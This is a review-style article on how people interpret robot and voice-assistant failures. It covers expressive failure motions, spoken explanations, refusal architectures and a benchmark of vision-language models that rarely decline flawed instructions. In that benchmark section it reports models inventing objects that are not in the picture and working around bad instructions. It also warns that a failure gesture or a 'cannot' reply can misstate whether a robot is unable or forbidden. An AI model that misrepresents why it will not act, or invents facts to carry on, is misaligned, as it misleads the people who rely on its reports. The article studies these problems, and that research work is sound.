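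Participants in Mirnig's experiment also followed the robot's strangest request, which was to throw the blocks on the floor. Of the 19 people on video, 17 threw them and two bent down and placed them there. They laughed or glanced about, which suggests that they found the request odd, but they did not dismiss it as a malfunction. They were probably more obliging in a laboratory than they would have been at home.

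The form of a robot's error can affect how people interpret it, even when the robot benefits either way. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Short and colleagues, the robot cheated some players by announcing a gesture it had not made, and others by changing its gesture. According to Mirnig and colleagues, players took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for deliberate cheating. Perhaps people expect machines to get words wrong but find it harder to see a well-timed hand movement as an accident.

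People may also revise their view of a robot's behavior when they learn more about what happened inside it. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Rudaz and Licoppe of a robot that displayed the words its speech recognition had picked up. Participants often saw something the robot had done as a problem only after they read that text.

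### Who decides that a robot has failed

In nearly all of this work, researchers decide what counts as a failure. Muravyov and Cila (2026) object to this in *Designing with Fallibility*. They argue that the field gives designers the authority to interpret breakdowns and reduces users to sources of data, such as gaze and laughter, and they cite the 2015 video analysis and Mirnig's experiment as examples. They also mention a study that excluded four participants because the researchers could not be sure they had noticed the failure. Such exclusions are a problem for research on attribution because they make people look more alert to robot failures than they are.

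Experiments with one person and one robot also leave out the other people who deal with failures outside the lab. Muravyov and Cila point to care homes, where it is often the staff who reset a robot that has stopped responding, explain the malfunction and calm confused residents. The residents don't have to guess the cause because a care worker gives them one, much as the experimenter did for the onlooker at the robot bar.

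Muravyov and Cila's example of a disputed failure is the delivery robots that Starship introduced on American university campuses. Some students started a petition against the robots and others used them in pranks, though the robots had no technical fault. The designers mostly responded with lights, signals and polite voice prompts. Muravyov and Cila argue that this addressed the problem only superficially. In their view, some failures show that a robot is unsuitable for a place, and people are then right to distrust it.

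Muravyov and Cila followed citations from existing reviews rather than surveying the field systematically, so they can't establish how common these habits are. The criticism also applies only partly to the studies above. The coders of the 2015 videos tried to take the participant's view, and the betting researchers reported that many people disagreed with them about the thermos. Still, the researchers decided what a participant would have seen, and a bet on the robot in the thermos video lost $2 even if the bettor thought the robot had succeeded. An experiment with money at stake needs a rule like this, and the instructions did specify the water bottle.

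## Robots that show through movement what they cannot do

When a robot slips, people can at least see what it was attempting. Many robots stop before they visibly attempt anything, so some researchers have designed movements for the moment of failure. These build on an older distinction between predictable and legible motion, which *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains. Predictable motion is what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, usually a short and efficient path. Legible motion lets someone who doesn't know the goal guess it early, typically because the robot exaggerates its movement towards it. This is harder for a robot that cannot reach its goal, because it has to show both what it was trying to do and what stopped it.

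### Reacting to a failure

*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) was an early attempt that used film animation. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, animated a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, in four scenes where it opened a door, delivered a drink, showed someone into a room and asked for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before acting. In some it reacted to the outcome, rolling away at a lively pace after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure.

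The 273 online viewers rated the robot's competence and intelligence from 1 to 7. Robots that reacted averaged 4.72 and those that did not averaged 3.86. Succeeding at the task made about the same difference (4.74 against 3.86). The averages for reacting and not reacting combine successes and failures, so it is unclear how much reacting raised ratings after a failure alone.

More worryingly, forethought made viewers surer of what the robot was trying to do (5.69 against 5.20), but their descriptions were no more accurate. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the scenes already made the robot's goal obvious, since a robot facing a door is probably going to open it. They did not ask viewers why the robot had failed, and a slump would make sense whether the door was locked or the robot's arm was too weak.

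### Computing an attempt that cannot succeed

Kwon and colleagues wanted a movement that also reveals the obstacle and that the robot can compute without an animator. Their method covers tasks in which the robot's hand must reach a final position, x_d, but cannot get past a failure point, x_f. If a cup is too heavy to lift, x_f is where the hand first grips the cup and x_d is directly above it. The robot moves its hand to x_f as usual, then keeps it there and moves the rest of its body in what Kwon and colleagues call an attempt.

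To find the attempt, the robot searches for the trajectory ξ, a sequence of joint positions ξ₀, ξ₁, … ξ_T, that solves this problem:

minimise c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

subject to hand(ξₜ) = x_f at every step t, with no collisions.

The first term, c, is low when the attempt resembles the movement a capable robot would have made. The second is the sum of the squared changes between successive joint positions, so it is larger when the motion is jerky. Turning a joint 10 degrees in one jump adds 100, for example, while two steps of 5 degrees add 25 each, or 50 in total. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

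The hand cannot move, so c has to measure resemblance using other parts of the body. Kwon and colleagues tried three versions of c on a simulated PR2. The versions in the table all use the same measure of distance.

| What the cost function compares | Lifting a heavy cup | Pushing an immovable shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The change in joint positions with the change in a successful attempt (c_q) | The elbow moves down | The robot moves away from the shelf, as if pulling |
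| The movement of the elbow and shoulder with their own movement in a successful attempt (c_b) | The elbow rises | The robot swings to the left |
| The movement of the elbow, shoulder and base with the movement the hand would have made (c_ee) | The elbow rises | The robot moves towards the shelf |

The swing to the left shows why copying a successful robot too faithfully can mislead. An arm straightens as it pushes something away, and the PR2's elbow moves inward as a result. On its own, that inward movement doesn't look like pushing. The third function worked for both tasks because the elbow, shoulder and base all move the way the hand should have gone. In symbols,

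c_ee = Σ d(v_b, w), where w = x_d − x_f.

Here v_b is the distance and direction that body part b moves during the attempt, w is the movement the hand would have made, and d measures how poorly the two match. The sum runs over the elbow, shoulder and base.

Kwon and colleagues compared three choices of d. With θ as the angle between v and w, they are:

- Squared distance: ‖v − w‖²
- Negative dot product: −‖v‖ ‖w‖ cos θ
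- Projection measure: −‖v‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

Suppose the hand should have risen 10 cm. The next table scores three elbow movements, and the lowest score in each column is best.

| Elbow movement | Squared distance | Negative dot product | Projection measure, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm straight up | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 20 cm at 45 degrees | 217 | −141 | −71 |
| 20 cm straight up | 100 | −200 | −200 |

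Squared distance favours an exact copy and penalises exaggeration, even in the right direction. The dot product favours large movements, which are easier to see, but it scores the 20 cm diagonal (−141) better than 10 cm straight up (−100), since lower scores are better. The projection measure also favours large movements, but it scores the diagonal worse than 10 cm straight up, because it uses the cube of cos 45° (about 0.35) where the dot product uses cos 45° itself (about 0.71). The diagonal therefore scores −10 × 20 × 0.35, or about −71.

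The exponent k determines how far from vertical a large movement can be and still score higher than a smaller vertical one. With k = 1, which is the dot product, a 20 cm movement scores higher than 10 cm straight up as long as it stays within 60 degrees of vertical. The limit falls to about 37 degrees for k = 3 and 22 degrees for k = 9. The exponent also has to be odd, because with an even one a movement straight down would score as well as one straight up.

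The simulated robot's behavior mostly matched these numbers. With squared distance, it barely moved when it should have been pushing the shelf. With the dot product, its elbow twisted towards the middle of its body when it should have been lifting the cup. The projection measure worked for both tasks, with k = 9 in this comparison and k = 3 in the later experiments. Kwon and colleagues chose the best combination by looking at the motions, so there is no evidence of how viewers would have ranked the alternatives. The computation took about half a second when the robot's base stayed still and a few seconds when it moved, fast enough for a robot to plan its attempt after discovering that it is stuck.

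### What viewers understood

Two preliminary studies, each with 60 online participants, determined the speed of the robot's movements and the number of attempts. Participants knew the robot's goal and the obstacle, and judged which version expressed them best. They preferred the robot to make its attempt quickly and return more slowly, and to do this three times instead of once.

In the main study, 120 people each watched one of five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, pushing a stuck shelf forwards, pushing it sideways, opening a locked cabinet or turning a locked door handle. Half saw the computed attempt. The other half saw a method from earlier research, in which the robot repeated its failing action, backing away and returning to the point of failure three times.

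Among people who saw the computed attempt, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gain was largest for the two shelf tasks. A robot reaching for a cup is probably trying to pick it up, but a hand resting against a shelf could have many purposes.

People found the cause harder to identify than the goal. When the robot repeated the failure, viewers gave the correct cause, such as the cup being too heavy, an average rank of 3.02. Ranking the five causes at random would give an average of 3, so viewers learned essentially nothing about why the robot failed. With the computed attempt, the average rank improved to 1.98, though many viewers still ranked another cause first. One of the other four causes was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which Kwon and colleagues also counted as plausible.

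Participants then saw the other robot and rated both. They found the robot with the computed attempts more trustworthy and a better teammate, and they were more willing to help it and to work with it again. Weiner's theory predicts this greater willingness to help when people see inability, but it could also arise because people can only help a robot if they know what it is trying to do. Rating two robots side by side tends to make the differences between them look larger than if each person saw only one.

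### Inability or a missing permission

The three wrong causes on the list were that the robot had broken down or crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was "waiting for permission". Because the list included the last cause, the experiment directly tested whether people can tell inability from prohibition. A robot that needs permission has no reason to strain at the cup, so visible effort should count against that explanation.

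The computed attempt lowered the average rating of the three wrong causes, but Kwon and colleagues report only that average. Two of the causes, a crash and a lack of know-how, also leave the robot unable to do the task. The average could have fallen because fewer people suspected a crash, while just as many thought the robot needed permission. The list also left out unwillingness, such as the robot having decided to leave the cup alone.

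The method does not distinguish these causes, because its inputs are the failure point and the goal, not the reason the hand stops. If a rule forbade the robot to lift a light cup, the same program would raise the robot's elbow in the same way, and viewers would presumably conclude that the cup was heavy. The movement is good evidence of inability only if designers reserve it for inability. Otherwise it can mislead people just as a chatbot's stated reason can.

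The method applies only when the robot's hand cannot reach its target position, so it can't express a failure to grasp or see an object. Kwon and colleagues also leave open when a robot should add a spoken explanation. Their participants watched videos, so the results may differ for people standing next to a robot that they might have to help.

### Too heavy or too weak

Kwon and colleagues did not intend their method to show whether a cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak. Either way, the robot cannot lift that cup, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about the next one. Someone who thinks the cup is too heavy will probably hand the robot a lighter one, while someone who thinks the robot is too weak may stop asking it to lift things.

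The timing of a robot's movement might help people tell whether a difficulty comes from the object or from the robot. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path at different speeds, with and without a pause. Slower movement made the cup seem heavier but hardly affected how competent the robot seemed. Pausing made the robot seem less competent and less confident without changing how heavy the cup seemed. This suggests that people would attribute a slow, steady lift to the cup's weight and a halting one to the robot's limited ability.

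Participants in that experiment never saw a robot fail, so the idea needs testing on failed lifts. It also conflicts with Kwon's preliminary study, in which viewers who already knew the cup was heavy preferred fast attempts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a fast attempt looks purposeful, as if the robot were putting more energy into it. A movement that shows effort clearly may therefore not show weight well.

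### Gestures that a language model writes

Later work has extended expressive movement to more kinds of robot and message, usually without asking viewers what caused the failure. Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the code for a robot's gestures from short instructions. To show a mistake it could recover from, a simulated four-legged robot turned away, lowered its legs and flashed red lights, then returned to its place and flashed green. To show one it could not recover from, it sank down, showed red lights, bowed and stayed there.

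In Weiner's terms, this pair of gestures conveys stability, because the green light implies that trying again is worthwhile. Neither gesture shows what went wrong. In two online studies of a mobile robot, with 30 and 24 participants, viewers rated how well they understood each behaviour and how competent it looked. Their ratings of the two mistake gestures did not differ significantly from their ratings of versions based on Dooley's animations, but this does not establish that the two sets were equally good. The code for the recoverable mistake ran correctly on the robot in only three of five attempts. Large general-purpose models are increasingly used to choose robots' expressive behaviour, as *EmoPose* (2026) notes.

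### A lamp that shakes its head

In *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a movement much closer to Kwon's. They built a robot shaped like a desk lamp, and in one of six scenes a user directed it to a spot it could not reach. A plain version moved towards the spot, stopped at its limit and announced the error. An expressive version hesitated first, stretched as if making an effort, looked back at the user and shook its head before speaking.

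Across all six scenes, the 21 people who rated the videos gave the expressive robot 56 out of 100 and the other version 29. The difference came mainly from social scenes such as playing music. In the three practical scenes, including the failure scene, the two versions did not differ significantly in perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

The study had so few raters, all recruited inside the company, that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The plain robot also made most of the problem clear already. It too stretched towards the spot, and one viewer thought it "seemed to struggle". Both versions then reported the error in words. Kwon's comparison robot only repeated its failure without speaking, so expressive movement could help much more.

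Some viewers disliked the extra effort. One said that the lamp's attempt to gain momentum "seems fake", and another expected people to grow impatient once the novelty wore off. The first complaint is fair for this kind of movement, since the lamp's designers scripted the struggle in advance. Kwon's robot likewise raises its elbow after finding that it can't lift the cup, so the attempt can't succeed and only informs whoever is watching.

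### Lights

Lights can also signal a limit, even on a robot without an arm or a head. In *Enhancing Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare* (2025), people rated light patterns on a NAO robot in a caregiving role as more understandable and accurate than its hand and head gestures, but the patterns were general cues and did not signal limits. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared expressive movement with lights, text and sound on a four-legged robot. Its 210 participants predicted what the robot would do next, for instance at a crosswalk, so this study also concerns the robot's intentions rather than its limits.

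Lights have a disadvantage in showing why a robot isn't doing a task. A rising elbow resembles lifting, but a red light doesn't resemble a heavy cup or a missing permission, so people would have to learn what each colour means. Once they had, a designer could use different colours for inability and prohibition, a distinction that is harder to show with movement.

### Hesitation and doubt

Some robots fail because they don't know something, such as which of two cups the user meant. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, distinguish this from physical incapability, since a robot may be able to pick up an object but unsure which one to pick up. They designed arm movements to express four states. In the confident movement, the arm went straight to its target with one pause. In the curious one, it looked at the target from several angles on the way. In the hesitant one,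 it paused five times and slowly drew back three times, and in the fearful one, it pulled back abruptly and shivered.

The 55 online viewers chose one of six labels for each animation. The intended label was the most common choice every time, with 47 viewers choosing it for the confident arm, 38 for the fearful one, 34 for the hesitant one and 29 for the curious one. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that viewers could have worked out some labels by elimination because they saw all four animations together. Before seeing any labels, viewers most often described the hesitant arm as "confused", which is encouraging because confusion suggests a lack of knowledge more than a lack of strength.

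People can still mistake a robot's uncertainty about what to do for inability. Bector and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success, and Zhou's viewers also judged a pausing robot less competent. Someone who sees an arm waver over two cups may therefore think the robot is bad at picking up cups, when it only needs to be told which one to take.

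The fearful arm comes closest to expressing unwillingness, because its designers meant the movement to signal possible danger. A robot that pulls back from a hot pan may be able to grip the handle but choose not to because of the risk. Viewers mostly recognised the fear, but 14 of the 55 chose "fearful" for the hesitant arm. Bector and colleagues did not ask viewers whether the robot could have reached the object if it had continued, so their labels don't show whether they thought it was unable or unwilling.

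## Robots that say in words why they failed or will not obey

A robot can name the cause of a failure directly in speech, which it can rarely do through movement. Listeners are unlikely to confuse "this cup is too heavy for me" with "I'm not allowed to lift this". But the explanation helps only if it is true and contains the detail the listener needs.

### Explanations that help people fix the problem

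Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which details people need. They simulated a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, carrying objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, such as the object being missing, out of reach or too close to other things. Participants first named the cause and a remedy for six failures without help, then did the same for twelve more.

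During those twelve, one group still received no explanation, and four groups each received a different kind. The shortest kind gave only the failed action: "Robot could not find the object." Another added the reason, in this case that something hid the object from view. The other two repeated these but also mentioned the last step that had worked, such as scanning the objects at that location.

People who were told why the robot failed improved more at identifying the cause than people who were told only which action failed. Mentioning the last successful step also helped, compared with no explanation, and giving both the reason and the last successful step worked best. That combination was especially useful for faults in the robot's own hardware or software, which people can't see by looking at the room. People who were told the reason also suggested significantly better fixes than people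 given no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no such advantage over people told only which action failed.

A helper who is told only "Robot could not find the object" learns that the robot was unable to do the task, but almost nothing about how to fix the problem. A helper who knows that the object is hidden can move whatever is in front of it. The test was easier than real life because each failure had exactly one cause and one remedy, and it had only 13 to 15 people in each group.

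### How often the explanation names the wrong cause

In that experiment the researchers wrote the explanations and knew the cause of every failure, but a working robot has to find the cause itself. Das and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn information from the robot, such as its distance from the object and which actions had succeeded, into a sentence explaining the failure. They trained it on simulated kitchens and tested it on failures in a simulated office.

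The network gave the right explanation 81.81% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. The researchers counted any departure from the expected wording as an error, but many of the errors they describe were real confusions between causes. For instance, the network often mixed up "too far away" and "too close to others". A person wrongly told that an object was too far away would probably push it towards the robot, when the object needed more space around it.

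In a second experiment, with 41 people, the network's explanations helped participants identify causes about as well as the handwritten ones did. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also chosen the best of the ten versions by its performance in the office simulations, the same setting participants saw. And participants learned after each answer how well they had done, so they could notice that an explanation was unreliable, while people at home would find out only when the remedy didn't work.

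This network could produce only the kinds of sentence it had learned. A large language model can phrase an explanation for almost any situation, but Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, warn against relying on such models alone when people interact with robots, because the models produce fluent text without regard to whether it is accurate. They were writing about GPT-3, which is several generations old, but newer models have the same problem if they don't receive information about what happened inside the robot. A model given only a camera image of a motionless arm has to guess the cause, much as a bystander does.

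### Warnings, admissions and blame

A robot can also mention a limit before it fails. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, showed 317 people a story about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot for a Coke. In most versions the robot brings a Sprite. In half of these, the robot had warned Chris that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas.

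People rated the service 4.64 out of 5 when the robot brought the right can, and 2.32 when it brought the wrong one and did nothing to soften the failure. The warning, an apology, a free drink and an offer to try again each reduced the damage.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people expect too much of robots. Someone who easily tells cans apart may assume that a robot can too, and a robot that speaks well may seem likely to understand speech well. A warning corrects this, and people who had read it rated the task as harder for the robot. But the spoken warning may not fully explain the higher ratings, because that version of the story also told readers that the robot was confused by the cans.

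There is a similar problem with the apology, the free drink and the offer to try again. In all three cases the robot began by saying "I thought this was Coke", while the comparison robot said only "OK." From that first sentence, Chris learns that the robot misidentified the can rather than ignoring the order. No group received that sentence alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanation contributed.

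Explaining a failure may do little to reduce blame. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people blamed a robot more for a failure the more autonomous it was, and giving the reason did not help much. Weiner's idea of controllability may explain this. A robot that makes its own decisions looks as if it could have done otherwise, and saying "I thought this was Coke" explains the error without showing that the robot couldn't have avoided it.

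### Five checks before a robot obeys

These robots all tried to do what people asked. Refusing is a separate problem, because the robot must first decide that it should not try. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it:

- Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically able to do it, both normally and at the moment.
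- Priority and timing: it is able to do it right now, given its other goals.
- Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey.
- Permissibility: the act would not violate a norm.

If a robot lacks the knowledge or capacity to carry out an instruction, the failure is a case of inability. The difference between what the robot can "normally" do and what it can do "at the moment" corresponds to stability in Weiner's scheme, so an instruction that fails because of a flat battery or bad timing is worth repeating later. Failures on role and permissibility are mostly cases of prohibition.

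Most earlier systems could refuse only for lack of knowledge or ability. Briggs and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when a robot considers nothing else. A robot might follow any stranger in the street who says "Please follow me." If a contractor asks for one more plank, the robot might tear it off the neighbour's fence. In both examples, the robot knows how to do the task and can do it.

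*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) points out that the five conditions are tests for adopting a goal, not grounds for refusing one. There may be nothing wrong with following the stranger in the street, but the robot has no obligation to do it, and under the five conditions that is enough for a refusal. "I don't take instructions from you" would be the accurate reply, and it implies no objection to the act.

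### How the failed check selects the sentence

The software that Briggs and Scheutz describe combines some of these conditions. After confirming that the person has given the robot an instruction, it runs the checks below in order and stops at the first one that fails.

| What the software checks | What the robot says if the check fails |
|---|---|
| Does it know a way to reach the goal? | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." |
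| Should it adopt the goal, given who is asking and what its norms are? | A sentence based on the fact that stood in the way, such as "But, it is unsafe." |
| Has the goal failed? | A sentence giving the recorded reason, or "Sorry, I cannot do that" if there is none |

If the instruction passes every check, the robot says "Okay." The second check uses a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

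Here α is the robot and φ is the result that the speaker wants. The first part means that the robot is obliged to bring about φ, and the second that it is not permitted to leave φ undone. If both hold, the robot adopts φ as a goal. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. If φ might harm anyone, including the robot, the software classes it as unsafe, and every robot is then permitted to leave it undone. This rule permits the robot to decline but does not forbid it to act, so "I don't have to" would be a closer translation than "I may not".

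In this design, statements of inability should come from the first and third checks, and objections from the second. A demonstration with a NAO robot does not fit this division neatly. The robot sat down and stood up on command, but when a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a surface, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the command, it replied, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked at the next command.

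The robot could walk the whole time. At the first command, the software had no information about the edge, so the instruction passed the second check. The walking program then used sonar to look for hazards, found no support ahead and marked the goal as failed. That failure produced a sentence with "cannot". By the second command, the software had stored the fact about the edge, and the safety rule blocked the goal at the second check. The promise to catch the robot gave the software an exception to that rule.

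So the word "cannot" showed which step of the program had stopped the robot, but not whether the robot lacked the ability. The stated reason made up for this by pointing to a problem that the person could solve by offering to catch the robot, unlike a fault such as broken legs. The general reply, "Sorry, I cannot do that", would have given the person no reason to make that offer. But the exchange was staged, so it does not show how an ordinary user would have interpreted either reply.

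In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), a simulated robot that was forbidden to destroy things replied that it "cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action". The word "cannot" suggests inability, but the rest of the sentence explains that the action is forbidden. In *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019), a person teaches a small robot never to grab a person and to say "I'm not allowed to" instead. Because this reply is part of the rule, a weak motor can't trigger it. However, the system could not reliably recognise people, so the robot might still have applied the rule to the wrong object.

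A robot that stops checking a command at the first reason to refuse it can also mislead people. If it checks its abilities first, and someone tells it to do something both wrong and beyond its skills, it will say only that it doesn't know how, and the person may conclude that it would otherwise have agreed. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that the robot should give the moral reason, either with the inability or instead of it, so that it doesn't seem to condone the request. Giving both is probably better for the listener, because a robot that gave only the moral reason would appear able to do something it can't.

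### How strongly to word a moral refusal

Jackson and colleagues also tested how harsh a moral refusal should be. They showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other made an improper request. It was either minor (a hint about how to win) or serious (checking whether there was money in the absent student's wallet). Pepper answered with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

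The researchers expected the best reply to be as severe as the offence, and the ratings of harshness largely supported this. Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and the evidence for this was overwhelming. They also tended to find the question too mild for the wallet, but the data were only about 2.7 times as likely if people found it too mild as if they found it about right. Pepper became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should choose the milder reply.

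Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, describe earlier experimental evidence for what they call bounded proportionality, in which a robot fits its response to the offence, within limits. People may not want a robot to be as harsh as a person could be.

Neither of Pepper's replies mentioned whether it could look inside the wallet. In an earlier study of refusals between people, cited by Jackson and colleagues, people who were unwilling to comply threatened the other person's self-image less the more able they said they were. Perhaps admitting "I could, but I won't" is more respectful than making an excuse. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the same holds for robots, because designers may make a robot unable to act unethically, which makes its willingness and ability hard to separate.

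People respond to a robot that objects. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a NAO robot to knock over towers of soda cans. It obeyed until they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building when they first saw it, and then it protested. If they insisted, it kept protesting and showed signs of distress, then gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others were still standing switched to another, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in.

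The protesting robot could probably have knocked over the tower, since it was knocking over similar ones in the same session. But a hidden person controlled it, and the researchers measured what participants did, not why they did it. Some may have felt sorry for the robot, while others may have thought the experimenters wanted the tower left standing.

### When a question sounds like consent

A robot can respond to an improper request by asking what exactly the person wants. Asked to look in a wallet, for example, it might reply, "Do you mean the brown one or the black one?" The question implies that the robot will look in one of them. Briggs and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from experiments by Williams and Jackson that asking for clarification about an inappropriate act can have a bad influence on the person who made the request and on bystanders. According to Jackson and colleagues,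 seemingly harmless questions from a robot in those experiments changed people's views of whether breaking a norm was permissible.

The Battleship experiment did not find such an effect. People's judgments of how permissible the act was depended on the request and not on Pepper's reply, even when the reply was a question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is because neither of Pepper's replies implied that it would comply. "Are you sure that you should be asking me" challenges the request, while "the brown one or the black one" only asks for details. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on whether the question presupposes that the robot will obey. Williams and Jackson are also among the researchers who make this argument, so a test by another group would be useful.

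*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* addresses the problem by having the robot check whether each possible meaning of an unclear request is permissible before it answers. The robot that could see two notebooks refused to destroy either one and waited, instead of asking which one to destroy. If only one meaning is acceptable, the robot can assume that the person intended it. But the person might have meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see, in which case the robot would choose the wrong vase in response to an innocent request.

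### How often robot planners decline

All these designs assume that the robot notices when something is wrong with an instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested whether current models do. It gave six vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text as input, 6,069 instructions based on photographs of indoor scenes. A robot should decline each of these instructions or ask for clarification, which the test also counted as declining. The table shows how often four of the models declined in each of the eight categories. One of the four, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, is a Google model built for planning robots' actions.

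| Problem with the instruction | Example | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not there | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 75.2% | 59.4% | 31.7% | 10.4% |
| Several objects fit | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 6.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Too vague | "Move that over there" | 20.5% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
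| Depends on taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 31.8% | 30.6% | 60.3% | 16.9% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 26.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 44.8% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 36.3% | 26.5% | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 28.5% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
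| All instructions | | 39.0% | 26.4% | 16.5% | 12.9% |

Of the other two models, Llama 4 Maverick declined 18.8% of the time and Qwen 3.5 27B declined 9.2%. All six models were available by May 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The row for physically impossible requests is based on only 50 instructions, compared with more than 1,000 for a missing capability.

When GPT-5.4 should have declined, it most often picked one of several possible objects without asking (964 cases). In 430 cases it invented an object that was not in the picture, and in 188 it proposed a physical test, such as squeezing something to see whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of the time with no extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting, perhaps because it used the additional reasoning to find workarounds.

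The default prompt probably lowered these scores, because it told each model to respond with what it would do to complete the task and never mentioned that it could decline. When the researchers added that declining was a valid choice and listed reasons for it, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

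This suggests that the models can often recognise a bad instruction but try to work around it unless told otherwise. The improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because the added reasons closely match the categories in the test. The test also contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The scores therefore can't show whether the added text made the models refuse ordinary requests too.

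When a planner rarely declines, the person giving the instruction cannot easily see its limits. Someone who asks whether the orange smells bad and watches the robot pick it up would naturally think that the robot can smell. Even when a model did decline, the scoring recorded only the refusal, not whether the reason given was correct.

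## Users' theories of why voice assistants misunderstand them

A voice assistant has no arm or face for users to watch, and it often gives the same short apology whatever went wrong. Users therefore come up with their own explanations, such as "it can't cope with my accent" or "it only listens for keywords". Researchers call these informal accounts of how a system works folk theories. Even a wrong folk theory can guide what someone does next. A person who blames their accent will probably speak more carefully, while one who has decided that the device is stupid may stop asking.

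Most of the examples below come from two studies. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana in the winter of 2014–15. Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017), in *What can I help you with?*, held focus groups with 20 members of a university community, most of whom seldom used Siri. The participants had tried six everyday tasks with it the day before, such as sending a text message and finding a recipe.

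### Blaming oneself, the device or the company

The table sorts the common theories by where users think the problem lies. The last column combines what users reported doing with what each theory would lead a person to try.

| Theory | Where it places the cause | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| My accent | User | Speaks slowly, exaggerates the pronunciation or puts on another accent |
| My phrasing | User | Rewords the request, or plans the sentence before speaking |
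| The noise | Surroundings | Repeats the request, or waits for somewhere quieter |
| It only listens for keywords | Device | Drops every other word |
| It is stupid | Device | Gives it only simple tasks, or gives up |
| It ignores me on purpose | Device | Argues or makes threats |
| The company is serving its own interests | Company | Uses a rival's app, or turns features off |

Users may blame either themselves or the device when a voice assistant misunderstands their accent. One of Luger and Sellen's participants had heard that assistants had trouble with some accents and guessed that hers was one of them. Cowan's participants also talked about "our accents", but they mostly blamed Siri. One had said "meal" clearly in a noisy place and gave Siri "a bad mark" because it kept mistaking the word for "mail".

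In Luger and Sellen's study, people who described themselves as non-technical were more likely to blame themselves for errors. One said of a failed search, "I wasn't using the right words", and others reported feeling stupid or slow. Users with more technical knowledge tended to blame the technology but were also more forgiving. One said that errors didn't really annoy him because he knew how hard speech recognition was. The non-technical users had started with higher expectations, which may have led them to assume that the mistakes were their own. With 14 participants, the study can only suggest this pattern.

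One technically knowledgeable user thought Siri was "searching for keywords and it doesn't care what you say around it". This theory was roughly right for assistants of the time, which matched requests against a list of expected phrases, but some commands also needed the details in a particular order.

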